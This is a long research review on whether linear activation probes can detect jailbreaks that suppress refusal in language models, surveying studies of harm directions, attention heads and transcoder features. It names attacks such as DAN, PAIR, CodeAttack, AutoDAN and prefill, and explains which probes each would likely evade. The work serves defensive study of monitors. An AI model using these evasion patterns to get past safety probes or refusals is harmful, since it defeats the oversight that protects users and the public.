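In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's weaknesses depend on its particular pretraining run. They took 75 one-billion-parameter models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave them all the same safety training. Following Zhao and colleagues, they computed a harm direction from activations at the last token of 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. Then they measured where other prompts fell along that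 direction.

In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these readings. This share, η², is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of all the readings, with prompts grouped by their last token. For example, if two prompts ending in a full stop have readings of 0 and 0.1, and two ending in the same word have readings of 1 and 1.1, the group averages are 0.05 and 1.05. Their variance is 0.25 and the variance of all four readings is 0.2525, so η² is 0.99 and a prompt's ending is enough to predict its reading almost exactly.

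The likely cause is a difference in how the instructions end. Of the harmful instructions that Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Subtracting the two averages therefore leaves 65% of whatever component distinguishes a final word from a final punctuation mark, which is unrelated to harmfulness.

This also explains why models from separate pretraining runs gave nearly identical harm readings in 21 of the 25 datasets, with correlations of about 0.99. That agreement would otherwise look like strong support for a universal harmfulness direction. Chang and colleagues corrected for the last token by subtracting from each reading the average for prompts with the same ending. The correlation fell to 0.74, close to the 0.73 to 0.80 they found for refusal readings after the same correction. The models therefore shared something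 beyond the ending, but a correlation between models can't show whether it was harmfulness, topic, refusal or something else. In the four remaining runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction was measuring.

They also tested whether, when two models from different runs disagreed about a prompt, the one with the higher reading refused it more often. The corrected correlation was 0.58 for the refusal direction in a late layer, but always between −0.14 and 0.14 for the harm direction. Taken alone, the harm direction's result is equally consistent with harmfulness being separate from refusal and with the direction measuring punctuation. Chang and colleagues stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

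Of the experiments behind Zhao and colleagues' account, the clustering result is the most vulnerable to this problem. If their harmful instructions mostly ended in words and their harmless ones in full stops, harmful requests from similar sources would cluster together at the last token whether or not the model refused them. That would produce the same first column in the table above. The ending should also have its strongest effect at that token, the only position where Zhao and colleagues found the pattern.

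The reply inversion task is much harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only distinguished words from full stops would make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. But a direction can fail to detect harmfulness and still change the model's judgment of it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 1 or 0 for harmfulness and 1 or 0 for ending in a word, and the difference in means is (1, 3). A harmful request that ends in a full stop then scores 1, while a harmless one that ends in a word scores 3, so the direction is useless as a detector. Adding (1, 3) to an activation still raises the harmfulness number by 1, and a model that uses that number will change its answer. Both papers could therefore be right if the direction contains a real harmfulness component but its scores mostly reflect something else.

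The 97% figure may not generalise to larger models or more varied prompts. Chang and colleagues used models several times smaller than the ones Zhao and colleagues studied, and their main prompt set consists entirely of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Harmfulness varies little within such a set, which leaves more of the variance for the last token to explain. The share might be lower on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

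The easiest precaution when building a probe is to make the harmful and harmless training examples end in the same way. Moving the probe to the formatting tokens, which are identical for every prompt, only partly removes the influence of the ending, because attention carries information forward from the instruction. In Chang and colleagues' models, the instruction's last token still explained between 19% and 57% of the variance in refusal readings at the very end of the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the activation there also reflects refusal instead of harm. A probe on the instruction's last token best avoids picking up refusal, but it is also the most exposed to how the sentence ends.

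### Danger, or a style of wording?

The ending illustrates a broader objection, that supposed harm and refusal directions mostly track how people phrase requests. Requests in harmful test sets tend to be blunt commands, so a direction could separate them from other text without representing danger. Probes for narrower kinds of harm show signs of this too. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) lists the words that such probes score highest, which include "say", "top" and "stopped" alongside relevant ones. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a high AUROC on prompts like the training data is often misleading, because a linear direction can rely on superficial features of vocabulary or structure.

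One critic tested the objection using 20 sets of four short texts. Each set varied content (harmful or neutral) and style (command or description) independently: a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a descriptive sentence about each object. The critic built a direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", and measured all 80 texts along it in nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. Style had a mean effect size (partial η²) of 0.64, compared with 0.08 for content. In 77% of the comparisons, the neutral text scored higher than the harmful one.

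That direction comes from the wording of refusals and agreements, so it unsurprisingly responds to wording, and it isn't the direction Zhao and colleagues measured. The critic's second attempt is more relevant. It used a direction calculated from the differences between harmful and neutral commands in the same style, such as bomb minus candle. Style still had an effect size of 0.61, compared with only 0.006 for content.

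Two features of the method make these numbers less damaging than they look. First, the critic averaged the activations over all the tokens, which dilutes a difference confined to "bomb" or "candle". The harmful and neutral versions differ in only a few words, while the commands and descriptions differ in most of them. Second, the critic used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If every harmful-minus-neutral difference contained the same harmfulness component, that component would hardly vary between them, and the method could miss it and find differences in topic instead. A plain average of the 20 differences would keep it.

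The objection is still worth raising against any probe, because jailbreaks often work by changing the style of a request, and a probe that had learned the style of blunt commands would fail on the same jailbreaks that stop the model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion result is some evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, since Latent Guard caught 75% of prompts whose wording had changed substantially. A stricter test would also use the last token of the instruction, but on pairs of requests with the same phrasing and ending that differ only in whether the thing requested is dangerous.

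## Which jailbreaks hide harmfulness as well as suppressing refusal?

A probe that avoids the refusal direction will still miss a jailbreak that lowers the prompt's position along the harmfulness direction. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found early evidence that many jailbreaks do this. They applied 24 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts through Vicuna 13B, an open chat model that is easy to jailbreak. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping the sentence structure and most of the words. They then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the end of the instruction. Matching the wording partly answers the objection that such directions only track style.

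Without a jailbreak, the average activation on the harmful questions had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with this direction. Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered the similarity substantially. They included AIM, a role-play prompt that worked on 97% of the requests, and a set of rules against apologies and disclaimers, which worked on 84%.

Some jailbreaks worked without lowering the harm reading much. Asking for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic worked on 67% of the requests, but lowered the reading less than that success rate would suggest. Removing the vowels from a request or replacing letters with symbols made the reading negative, but worked on fewer than 20% of the requests. Ball and colleagues suggest that Vicuna sometimes didn't understand these prompts. If so, the low reading isn't much of a danger, because a model can't usefully answer a request it doesn't understand.

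Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extended the experiment to 26 jailbreak types and seven models in the published version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm reading in most of the models, with the smallest drop in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not reliably predict how often a jailbreak worked. In Qwen1.5 14B, the "evil confidant" persona worked on 96% of the requests with a comparatively small drop. Hiding the request among poetry tasks caused some of the largest drops across the models, but worked on only 30% of the requests in Qwen. Noisy success rates may explain part of this. Ball and colleagues used the higher of two automated judges' scores, and one jailbreak scored 100% on Llama 3 8B because the model repeated the harmful question without answering it.

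Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop in the harmfulness component contributes to a jailbreak's success. For each type of jailbreak, they measured the shift it causes as the difference in mean activations between the jailbreak versions and the plain requests. Subtracting one type's shift from the model's activations usually restored refusals, even on other types of jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 66% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. When they removed the harmfulness component from the shift before subtracting it, 48% still worked. Most of what jailbreaks have in common in Vicuna therefore seems to lie along the harmfulness direction. In MPT 7B, removing the component changed the figure only from 5% to 7%, so jailbreaks there must work mostly in some other way.

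However, the direction may measure refusal as much as harmfulness. In one example, Ball and colleagues treat the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn as the end of the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations late in those tokens cluster by refusal. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless questions, but this could happen whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Ball and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the measurement with a direction averaged over all token positions. The drop remained but was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. These results are good evidence that a probe on the formatting tokens would lose much of its signal, but weaker evidence that the models had stopped recognising the harm.

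### Persona prompts, rewrites and code

Like Zhao and colleagues' work, *HARC* takes its harm reading from the last token of the instruction and its refusal reading from a formatting token after it. It covers successful prompts from three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", asks the model to play a character without rules. PAIR uses a second language model to reword a request repeatedly until the target answers. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task.

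At layer 27 of Llama, DAN prompts had a high harm reading and a low refusal reading. PAIR prompts had a harm reading below zero and a high refusal reading. CodeAttack prompts were low on both, close to benign prompts. The table shows what this implies for two linear probes on the prompt, one weighted along the harmfulness direction and the other along the refusal direction.

| Attack | Harm probe | Refusal-based probe |
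|---|---|---|
| DAN | Probably flags it | Probably misses it |
| PAIR | Probably misses it | Probably flags it |
| CodeAttack | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |

These entries are inferences from average projections, because *HARC* does not test probes at a fixed threshold. The share of prompts above a threshold depends on how widely the scores vary as well as on their average. Suppose an attack's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above 2. It flags about 16% of the prompts if the standard deviation is 1, but almost none if the standard deviation is 0.3.

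If the table is right, training a probe on harmfulness instead of refusal would help against DAN, hurt against PAIR and make little difference against CodeAttack. An operator could run both probes and flag a prompt when either score is high. That would cover DAN and PAIR, but it would also produce more false positives and still miss CodeAttack. Missing CodeAttack may matter more with larger models. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated judge rated the harmfulness of Llama's replies to CodeAttack at 0.35 for the 8B model and 0.69 for the 70B model. Qwen's score also rose with size, from 0.42 to 0.63.

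Oddly, the PAIR prompts got past Llama's refusals even though their refusal reading was high. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layer 27 is in the last fifth, which Arditi and colleagues excluded when they searched for directions that control refusal. A direction found that late might separate refused prompts from answered ones without influencing the reply much.

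How much the two probes would differ also depends on the layer. Llama's two directions are nearly at right angles at layer 27 but most closely aligned around layer 12, where a harm probe would have much of its weight along the refusal direction. The two readings can still differ there because they come from different tokens, and the harm reading for DAN prompts stays positive from layer 12 to layer 28. In Qwen, the cosine between the two directions stays between about 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at layer 28, so a layer that suits a probe on Llama may not suit one on Qwen.

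CodeAttack prompts look benign in Qwen too, but the results for PAIR conflict. *HARC* reports moderate to high values for PAIR on both of Qwen's directions in one appendix passage, but a harm reading below zero in both models in another.

Even in Llama, PAIR's negative harm reading may have little to do with harmfulness. *HARC* attributes the reading to PAIR's rewrites resembling educational or safety-minded text. But some of the most negative readings are in layers 0 to 4, which is very early for a model to represent what a paragraph is about. A simpler explanation is that the reading depends on the prompt's last token. The direction was computed from harmful requests in AdvBench and harmless ones in UltraChat, a separate collection of chatbot conversations. If the two collections tend to end differently, as Chang and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts did, a rewrite that ends in a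 full stop could score as harmless whatever it asks for. A DAN prompt that ends with the original request could score as harmful for the same reason.

### Once the reply begins

The harm signal comes back when the model starts to answer. *HARC* computes a separate harmfulness direction for replies by subtracting the average activation over the first 32 tokens of harmless replies from that of harmful ones. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts scored about as high along this direction as other harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack prompts scored only moderately above harmless ones. But another passage describes CodeAttack as looking fully benign at both the prompt and the reply, so it is uncertain how much of its harm signal returns.

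We should expect the signal to return once the model is processing harmful text that it has written itself, so its return doesn't show that the model had recognised the request as harmful earlier. The reported values also come from the token where each attack's signal peaks, which someone running a monitor wouldn't know in advance.

A probe on the reply could still use the signal, but only after the model had begun to answer. For this reason, the retraining method in *HARC*, which ties harmfulness to refusal, covers both the prompt and the reply. Attacks that force the opening words of the reply, like the one in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, are a separate problem because they leave the prompt's activations unchanged.

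### Is the harm signal intact but overridden?

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, argue that models do recognise the harmful content of jailbreak prompts, but that a separate "jailbreak concept" overrides that recognition. This is nearly the opposite of Ball and colleagues' conclusion. They studied nine attacks on five models from the Mistral, Vicuna and Llama families.

They looked for what they call the toxic concept by pairing harmful prompts with benign ones at random, subtracting the activations at the last token, and finding the main direction of the differences. They repeated this with jailbreak prompts in place of the harmful ones, then looked up which vocabulary words each direction favoured. In Mistral-7B, plain harmful prompts gave words such as "caution" and "warning", and so did PAIR rewrites and prompts with adversarial suffixes. When they compared jailbreak prompts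 with plain harmful ones, several attacks gave "sure" or "yes", which they took as signs of the jailbreak concept.

These word lists are weak evidence that the harm signal is intact. A direction doesn't show how strong a signal is, so a faint signal could produce the same words as a strong one. Words like "caution" and "disclaimer" could also reflect an upcoming refusal. For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful request, the toxic concept produced no words related to harm.

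Zhang and colleagues' detector is more informative. It flags a prompt only if the prompt matches both the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept, and it learns the toxic concept and its threshold from plain harmful and benign prompts. Its accuracy averaged 95% across the attacks and models. This figure appears to be the share of jailbreak prompts flagged, since detectors that caught no jailbreaks scored 0. If so, an average of at least 95% of the jailbreak prompts exceeded the toxicity threshold.

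That test included prompts that the models refused. A smaller test comes closer to measuring how often the detector misses jailbreaks that also get past refusal. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts that had got past all five models, used 30 to calibrate the detector, and tested it on the other 70. It missed between 12% and 21% of them, depending on the model. If the test used equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts, as they describe, a second accuracy measure they report implies that the detector also wrongly flagged roughly 11% to 24% of the benign ones.

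In another test, they took 850 prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that wraps requests in role-play instructions, and replaced the harmful requests with benign ones. Between 3% and 9% of these prompts still counted as toxic in Vicuna-7B and the two Llama models, compared with about 81% in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. In the latter two models, the toxic concept seems to respond largely to the role-play instructions, so a high score on an AutoDAN prompt doesn't show that the model recognised the request inside it.

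The override account and Ball and colleagues' account can both be partly right, because a jailbreak can lower an activation's component along the harmfulness direction and also change the activation in directions orthogonal to it. If the drop is near zero and the other change produces the answer, the jailbreak overrides an intact harm signal and a harm probe still works. A large drop means the jailbreak hides the harm. Ball and colleagues' subtraction experiment suggests that the drop matters a great deal in Vicuna 13B and very little in MPT 7B.

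### Probes applied to seven attacks

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) trained probes at every layer of five Llama and Vicuna models and applied them to prompts from seven attacks. The probes were trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and on safe versions that GPT-4 wrote, for example by changing "steal" to "protect". In Llama-2-7B, they separated ordinary harmful and safe prompts with about 99% accuracy from around layer 10 onward.

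The probes scored prompts from three attacks as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B. These attacks were ReNeLLM, which embeds the request in a format such as a table to complete, CodeChameleon, which encrypts it, and DeepInception, which places it inside nested stories. The probes scored PAIR and AutoDAN prompts as harmful in the late layers. They scored most attacks as safe in the first ten layers, but this means little because they were less accurate there even on ordinary prompts.

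PAIR's harmful score probably doesn't contradict the negative harm reading in *HARC*. He et al. used the last token of the prompt, and two of their three kinds of probe had directions that ran from words like "Sure" to words like "cannot" and "Sorry". Their probes are therefore closer to the refusal-based probe in the table above, which would also flag PAIR.

He and colleagues also found a possible reason why PAIR gets answers despite these signs of refusal. In Llama-2-7B, one attention head contributes most to words of refusal and another to words of agreement. On PAIR prompts, the refusal head contributed as much as it does on plain harmful requests, but the agreement head contributed 98% as much as it does on safe ones. Prompts with adversarial suffixes gave the same pattern, which fits the idea of an override. On DeepInception prompts, however, the refusal head fell to 10% of its usual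 contribution.

The same attack can work differently even in closely related models. ReNeLLM cut the refusal head's contribution to 38% in Llama-2-7B, but left it at full strength in Vicuna-7B, which comes from the Llama family. An operator who changes the model can't assume a probe will still miss the same jailbreaks.

AutoDAN is harder to reconcile with *HARC*, because AutoDAN prompts resemble DAN prompts, which had a low refusal reading. The difference may arise because models sometimes begin by refusing and then give the harmful answer anyway. He et al. found that prompts with this outcome scored as less safe than others with similar activity in the two heads, and their AutoDAN example is one such prompt. A refusal-based probe could be useful here, because it would flag a request that the model refuses only briefly.

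The evidence that code and encryption hide a request's harmfulness is more consistent, though not all of it agrees. CodeAttack prompts looked benign in both models in *HARC*, and CodeChameleon prompts did in Llama-2-7B. But Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged at least 92% of requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, in all five models. The detector may have been responding to the unusual format, because they tested benign requests only in AutoDAN prompts. Measuring how many harmless Base64 requests the detector flags would show whether it was.

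## Which parts of the network keep signalling harm after refusal fails?

The activation at any layer is a sum of outputs from many parts of the network, and a jailbreak can change some of those outputs without changing others. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured this for attention heads in two Llama models. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some of the heads that respond to harmful requests, but most kept responding. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied different components but concluded that jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on, and that a probe can't detect a feature once it is inactive.

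### Tracing refusal back to attention heads

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 attention heads. At each token position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones. It takes the weighted average of their activations, multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Apart from choosing the weights, these steps are linear, so researchers can calculate how much a head contributes along any direction.

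Yin and colleagues first computed the refusal direction r with Arditi and colleagues' method, at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. If a head turns an input x into Wx, its contribution along r is r·(Wx), which equals (Wᵀr)·x. The vector Wᵀr is the direction in the head's input that affects its output along r. They repeated this step layer by layer to give every earlier head its own direction and a score for how strongly its output favours refusal.

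These scores are approximate. The calculation leaves out the MLPs, the other main part of each layer, because they aren't linear. It also follows only the routes that pass through a head in every later layer, although a head's output can reach layer 12 directly through the residual stream.

Yin and colleagues compared the scores on harmless instructions, harmful requests the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests that the model answered. The attacks included adversarial suffixes, AutoDAN and PAIR. About 10,000 attempts produced only 378 pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama-2, and 176 for Llama-3-8B. Studying joint failure requires jailbreaks that the model answered, but these may be unusual.

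To sort the heads, they measured how much the score distributions for two sets of prompts overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). A head counts as responding to harm if its scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than half. It is stable if its scores on refused requests and successful jailbreaks overlap by more than half. The remaining heads are suppressed or strengthened, depending on which way the jailbreaks move their scores.

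| Heads | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed | 480 | 416 |
| Respond to harm, stable under jailbreaks | 43 | 80 |
| Respond to harm, suppressed by jailbreaks | 20 | 21 |
| Respond to harm, strengthened by jailbreaks | 19 | 17 |

About three quarters of the heads that respond to harm in Llama-2, and four fifths in Llama-3-8B, are stable or strengthened. Most of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened ones are mainly in layers 5 to 12. The group sizes depend heavily on the cutoff. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the number of suppressed heads in Llama-3-8B from 7 to 45, so it is clearer that the groups exist than how large they are.

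### What the suppressed and surviving heads do

Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by pushing their outputs away from refusal on harmful requests, without changing the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from 0% to 95%. The rate reached 99.5% with all 21 suppressed heads, compared with 4% for 21 random heads. In Llama-2, it was 84% with all 20 suppressed heads and 10% with random ones. Llama-3-70B needed about 40 heads for a similar effect, although Yin and colleagues had only 40 successful jailbreaks to identify them from.

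A jailbreak can therefore stop refusals by changing a very small part of the network. However, some of the replies counted as successes may not be very harmful. In one example, the request was about evading DNA order screening, and Llama-3-8B replied with a guide to using the screening tools.

The evidence about the strengthened heads is weaker. When Yin and colleagues suppressed them during successful jailbreaks, the average size of head scores in the later layers fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3-8B, so these heads sustain part of the signal. But the jailbreaks had already reduced the same average by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3-8B, compared with plain harmful requests. The average also ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal raises it as much as one that pushes equally hard for refusal. Yin and colleagues don't compare it with the average on harmless prompts, a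 comparison that would show how much of the remaining activity is related to harm.

A bigger concern is that the strengthened heads seem to respond mainly to the jailbreak text around a request. Yin and colleagues split each head's score into a part from the original request and a part from the jailbreak text. The request contributed little to the suppressed or strengthened heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The jailbreak text contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones.

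So the strengthened heads respond mainly to the wording of the jailbreak. A probe that relied on them might flag harmless requests with the same wording, as Zhang and colleagues' toxic concept did for role-play prompts in two models. The stable heads are more numerous, but their scores could also stay stable because a stronger response to the jailbreak text offsets a weaker response to the request.

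### A refusal direction without refusal

Yin and colleagues measured all of this along what they call the refusal direction, and many of the scores stayed high even when the model answered. Removing the direction stops refusals, but a high score along it doesn't guarantee one. The direction is usually computed as a difference in means, which mixes harmfulness with refusal, so some of the remaining signal may represent harmfulness.

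The gap could also arise because the contributions of different heads cancel out. Suppose two heads each add 3 along the refusal direction on a plain harmful request, for a total of 6. A jailbreak changes the first head's contribution to −3 and leaves the second at 3. The total is now 0, about the same as for a harmless prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that their adversarial suffix lowered the total to roughly the harmless level. A probe along that direction in the residual stream would miss the prompt, but a detector that measured each head separately could still pick up the second head's signal.

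Yin and colleagues' detector measures components separately. It projects each component's output onto the refusal direction and converts the result to standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It keeps only the components that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, averages the m highest scores on each new prompt, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it fits no weights, but they used labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold. The best m ranged from 38 of 952 components in Gemma-2-27B to 875 of 1,055 in Llama-3-8B, so for some models the detector averages the scores of most components.

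The detector was tested on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Results are reported as macro-F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals, counting a refusal as flagging the prompt as harmful. SALAD-Bench is one of the three datasets of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Refusals, all datasets | Detector, all datasets | Refusals, SALAD-Bench | Detector, SALAD-Bench |
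|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.270 | 0.976 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.437 | 0.985 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.964 |

The Gemma-2B scores on SALAD-Bench limit how often the detector and the refusals could have failed on the same prompt. On a balanced dataset, the detector's macro-F1 of 0.976 means that it missed fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts, while the refusals' score of 0.270 means that Gemma answered at least a quarter of them. Even if Gemma answered every harmful prompt the detector missed, the detector missed less than a fifth of the harmful prompts Gemma answered. A model that answered everything would score 0.333, so Gemma must also have refused at least a quarter of the harmless prompts. The comparison therefore makes its refusals look worse than successful attacks alone would.

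The detector did less well on Llama-2, one of the two models in the main head analysis. On the adversarial prompts from the HarmBench dataset, it scored 0.797, below the 0.832 for Llama-2's own refusals. The Llama-3-8B detector also wrongly flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems often refuse them, only somewhat fewer than the 67% the model itself refused.

### Features that jailbreaks hold down

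Swain and Dutta studied the MLPs using transcoders, auxiliary models that approximate an MLP's output with a large dictionary of features. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt. Each feature has an encoder vector e and is active when e·h exceeds a threshold, where h is the activation. Otherwise, its output is zero.

A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because other active features push the residual stream in the opposite direction. Suppose a harmful request contributes 5 to e·h and the threshold is 2, so the feature is active. Putting the request inside a story activates other features that contribute −4, so e·h falls to 1 and the feature outputs zero, although the request hasn't changed.

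Swain and Dutta proposed a score called counterfactual activation potential to find such features. The score is the product of how strongly refused harmful prompts drive a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often the model stops refusing when the feature is set to zero. It is meant to be large only when all three are large. But Swain and Dutta measure the first two relative to an average, so a feature that is below average on both can also score high. This was the case for the highest-scoring of the ten features they tested under jailbreaks in Gemma-3-4B. The test did not include the four features with the highest scores in that model.

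Fifty candidate features were chosen in each of five models because they were more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into an answer when set to zero. That is a low bar, since each feature was tested on up to 100 prompts and a single reversal was enough to count. The largest effects are more impressive. Removing one feature in Gemma-3-4B reversed 82.5% of the refusals on prompts where it was active, and the highest figure in Qwen3-8B was 54%.

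Next, they used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered, and compared each feature's activation before and after. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fell by 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9, while the suppression acting on it quadrupled. Most changes were much smaller. Of the 30 features tested in three instruction-tuned models, 20 fell and 10 rose, and the median fall among the 20 was 25%. The Gemma-3-4B feature whose removal had reversed 82.5% of refusals rose by 16%. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusal and remain active in a successful jailbreak, like the heads that survived in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

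Swain and Dutta also showed that suppression alone can cause refusals to fail. Multiplying the suppressing features' activations by eight, with the prompt unchanged, lowered the target features' activations by 42% on average and reversed 29% of refusals. Doing the same to random features from the same layers lowered the target activations by 6% and reversed 5% of refusals. But restoring a single feature to its original level in Gemma-2-2B brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 jailbreaks.

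### Can a probe detect a silent feature?

Swain and Dutta argue that a probe trained on activations cannot detect a suppressed feature. They are right if the probe's inputs are the features' outputs, because an inactive feature outputs zero whatever the reason. But an ordinary activation probe takes the residual stream as input, before the feature's threshold applies. In the example above, e·h is still 1 for the harmful request inside a story. It would be 0 for a harmless request and −4 for a harmless request inside the same story.

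A linear probe with weights e and a threshold of 2 would miss the harmful request, even though the activations still contain the information needed to detect it. A probe that also measured how story-like the prompt is could correct for the −4 and flag the request. The drive term in Swain and Dutta's score is also a linear measurement with weights e, computed as e·h with h averaged over the prompt.

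A classifier trained on the score's components gave the largest weights to the drive terms. It separated harmful from benign prompts in Gemma-2-2B with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the features' outputs and 0.546 for the refusal direction. However, the model had refused all the harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which method would detect successful jailbreaks. In Qwen3-8B, the features' outputs and the refusal direction were poor baselines, scoring 0.421 and 0.453, which is worse than guessing.

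### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers' findings mostly don't conflict, because the papers track different components. Swain and Dutta selected features that refusal depends on, then examined prompts where refusal had failed, so we should expect many of those features to be less active. We can infer little from this about parts of the network that represent harm but aren't needed for refusal. Yin and colleagues included every attention head, up to a certain layer, whose scores separated harmful from harmless prompts.

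The components also lie at different depths. Yin and colleagues stopped at layer 12 or 14, whereas most of Swain and Dutta's features are in the last fifth of the network. In Qwen3-8B, about half the candidates are in the final layer. Some features this late may have more to do with the wording of a refusal than with recognising harm. Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers because of the same concern.

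A plausible combined explanation is that harm signals in the middle layers often survive a jailbreak but fail to activate the later features that produce a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports part of this. It reports that harm and refusal have separate features, that harm features drive refusal features, and that jailbreaks suppress specific refusal features. Using these features also improved the classification of unfamiliar adversarial prompts.

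Jailbreaks suppress features in the middle layers too, though. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared layer-17 features of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful words with and without jailbreak text around them. All of the top 25 features they selected were less active with the jailbreak text, and only six still fired at all. They selected features that changed, but their method could have picked increases as well as decreases, so it is informative that all 25 fell. It is less clear that these features represent harm, because their automated descriptions include musicians, healthy drinks and Java code.

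Like Yin and colleagues' study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that jailbreaks reduce the combined influence of Llama-2's most important safety heads. But Yin and colleagues searched only up to layer 14, so they could not have found the heads that *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identified as most influential, which are in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. That paper studied a different attack on Llama-2-7B.

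### One layer or many?

A single-layer probe's performance depends heavily on which layer it reads. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), harm probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the early layers to 93% in the later ones, on a dataset that included attack prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a larger gap in Vicuna-7B, where a middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and an early-layer probe blocked 21.

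Even a well-placed probe can block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts, but adding it hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Pooling many components helps if a jailbreak suppresses only some of them. Suppose 100 components each score 2 standard deviations above the harmless average on harmful requests, and a jailbreak lowers 20 of them by 5 standard deviations. A probe that uses only one of those 20 scores −3, below the harmless average, while the mean of all 100 falls only from 2 to 1. If the components vary independently on harmless prompts, the standard deviation of that mean is 0.1, so a score of 1 still stands out. Real components are correlated, which makes the advantage smaller. If the jailbreak lowers all 100 by 2,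 the mean falls to 0 and pooling doesn't help.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the favourable case is common, at least among attention heads. Swain and Dutta's results suggest that the choice of components matters, because a pool containing only features that refusal depends on would tend to lose its signal when refusal fails. A one-layer probe on the residual stream receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it can separate surviving signals from suppressed ones only if they lie along different directions.

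Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, training linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each probe's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. These probes also monitored the model's reply, so the benefit of using more layers might be smaller for a probe that uses only the prompt. The attacks were a fixed collection, so the result doesn't show whether combining layers would withstand a targeted search like the one that defeated Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe on Vicuna.

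## What if the attack acts on the reply and leaves the prompt unchanged?

The jailbreaks described so far change the prompt, so they can change the activations that a probe uses. An attacker can instead leave the harmful request unchanged and end the input with the first few words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls this feature "prefill" in its documentation. Not every model allows it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't. People who run an open model themselves can always write the start of its reply, but they have no reason to run a probe against themselves, so the attack matters mainly for services that offer prefill.

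### Why the prompt's activations stay the same

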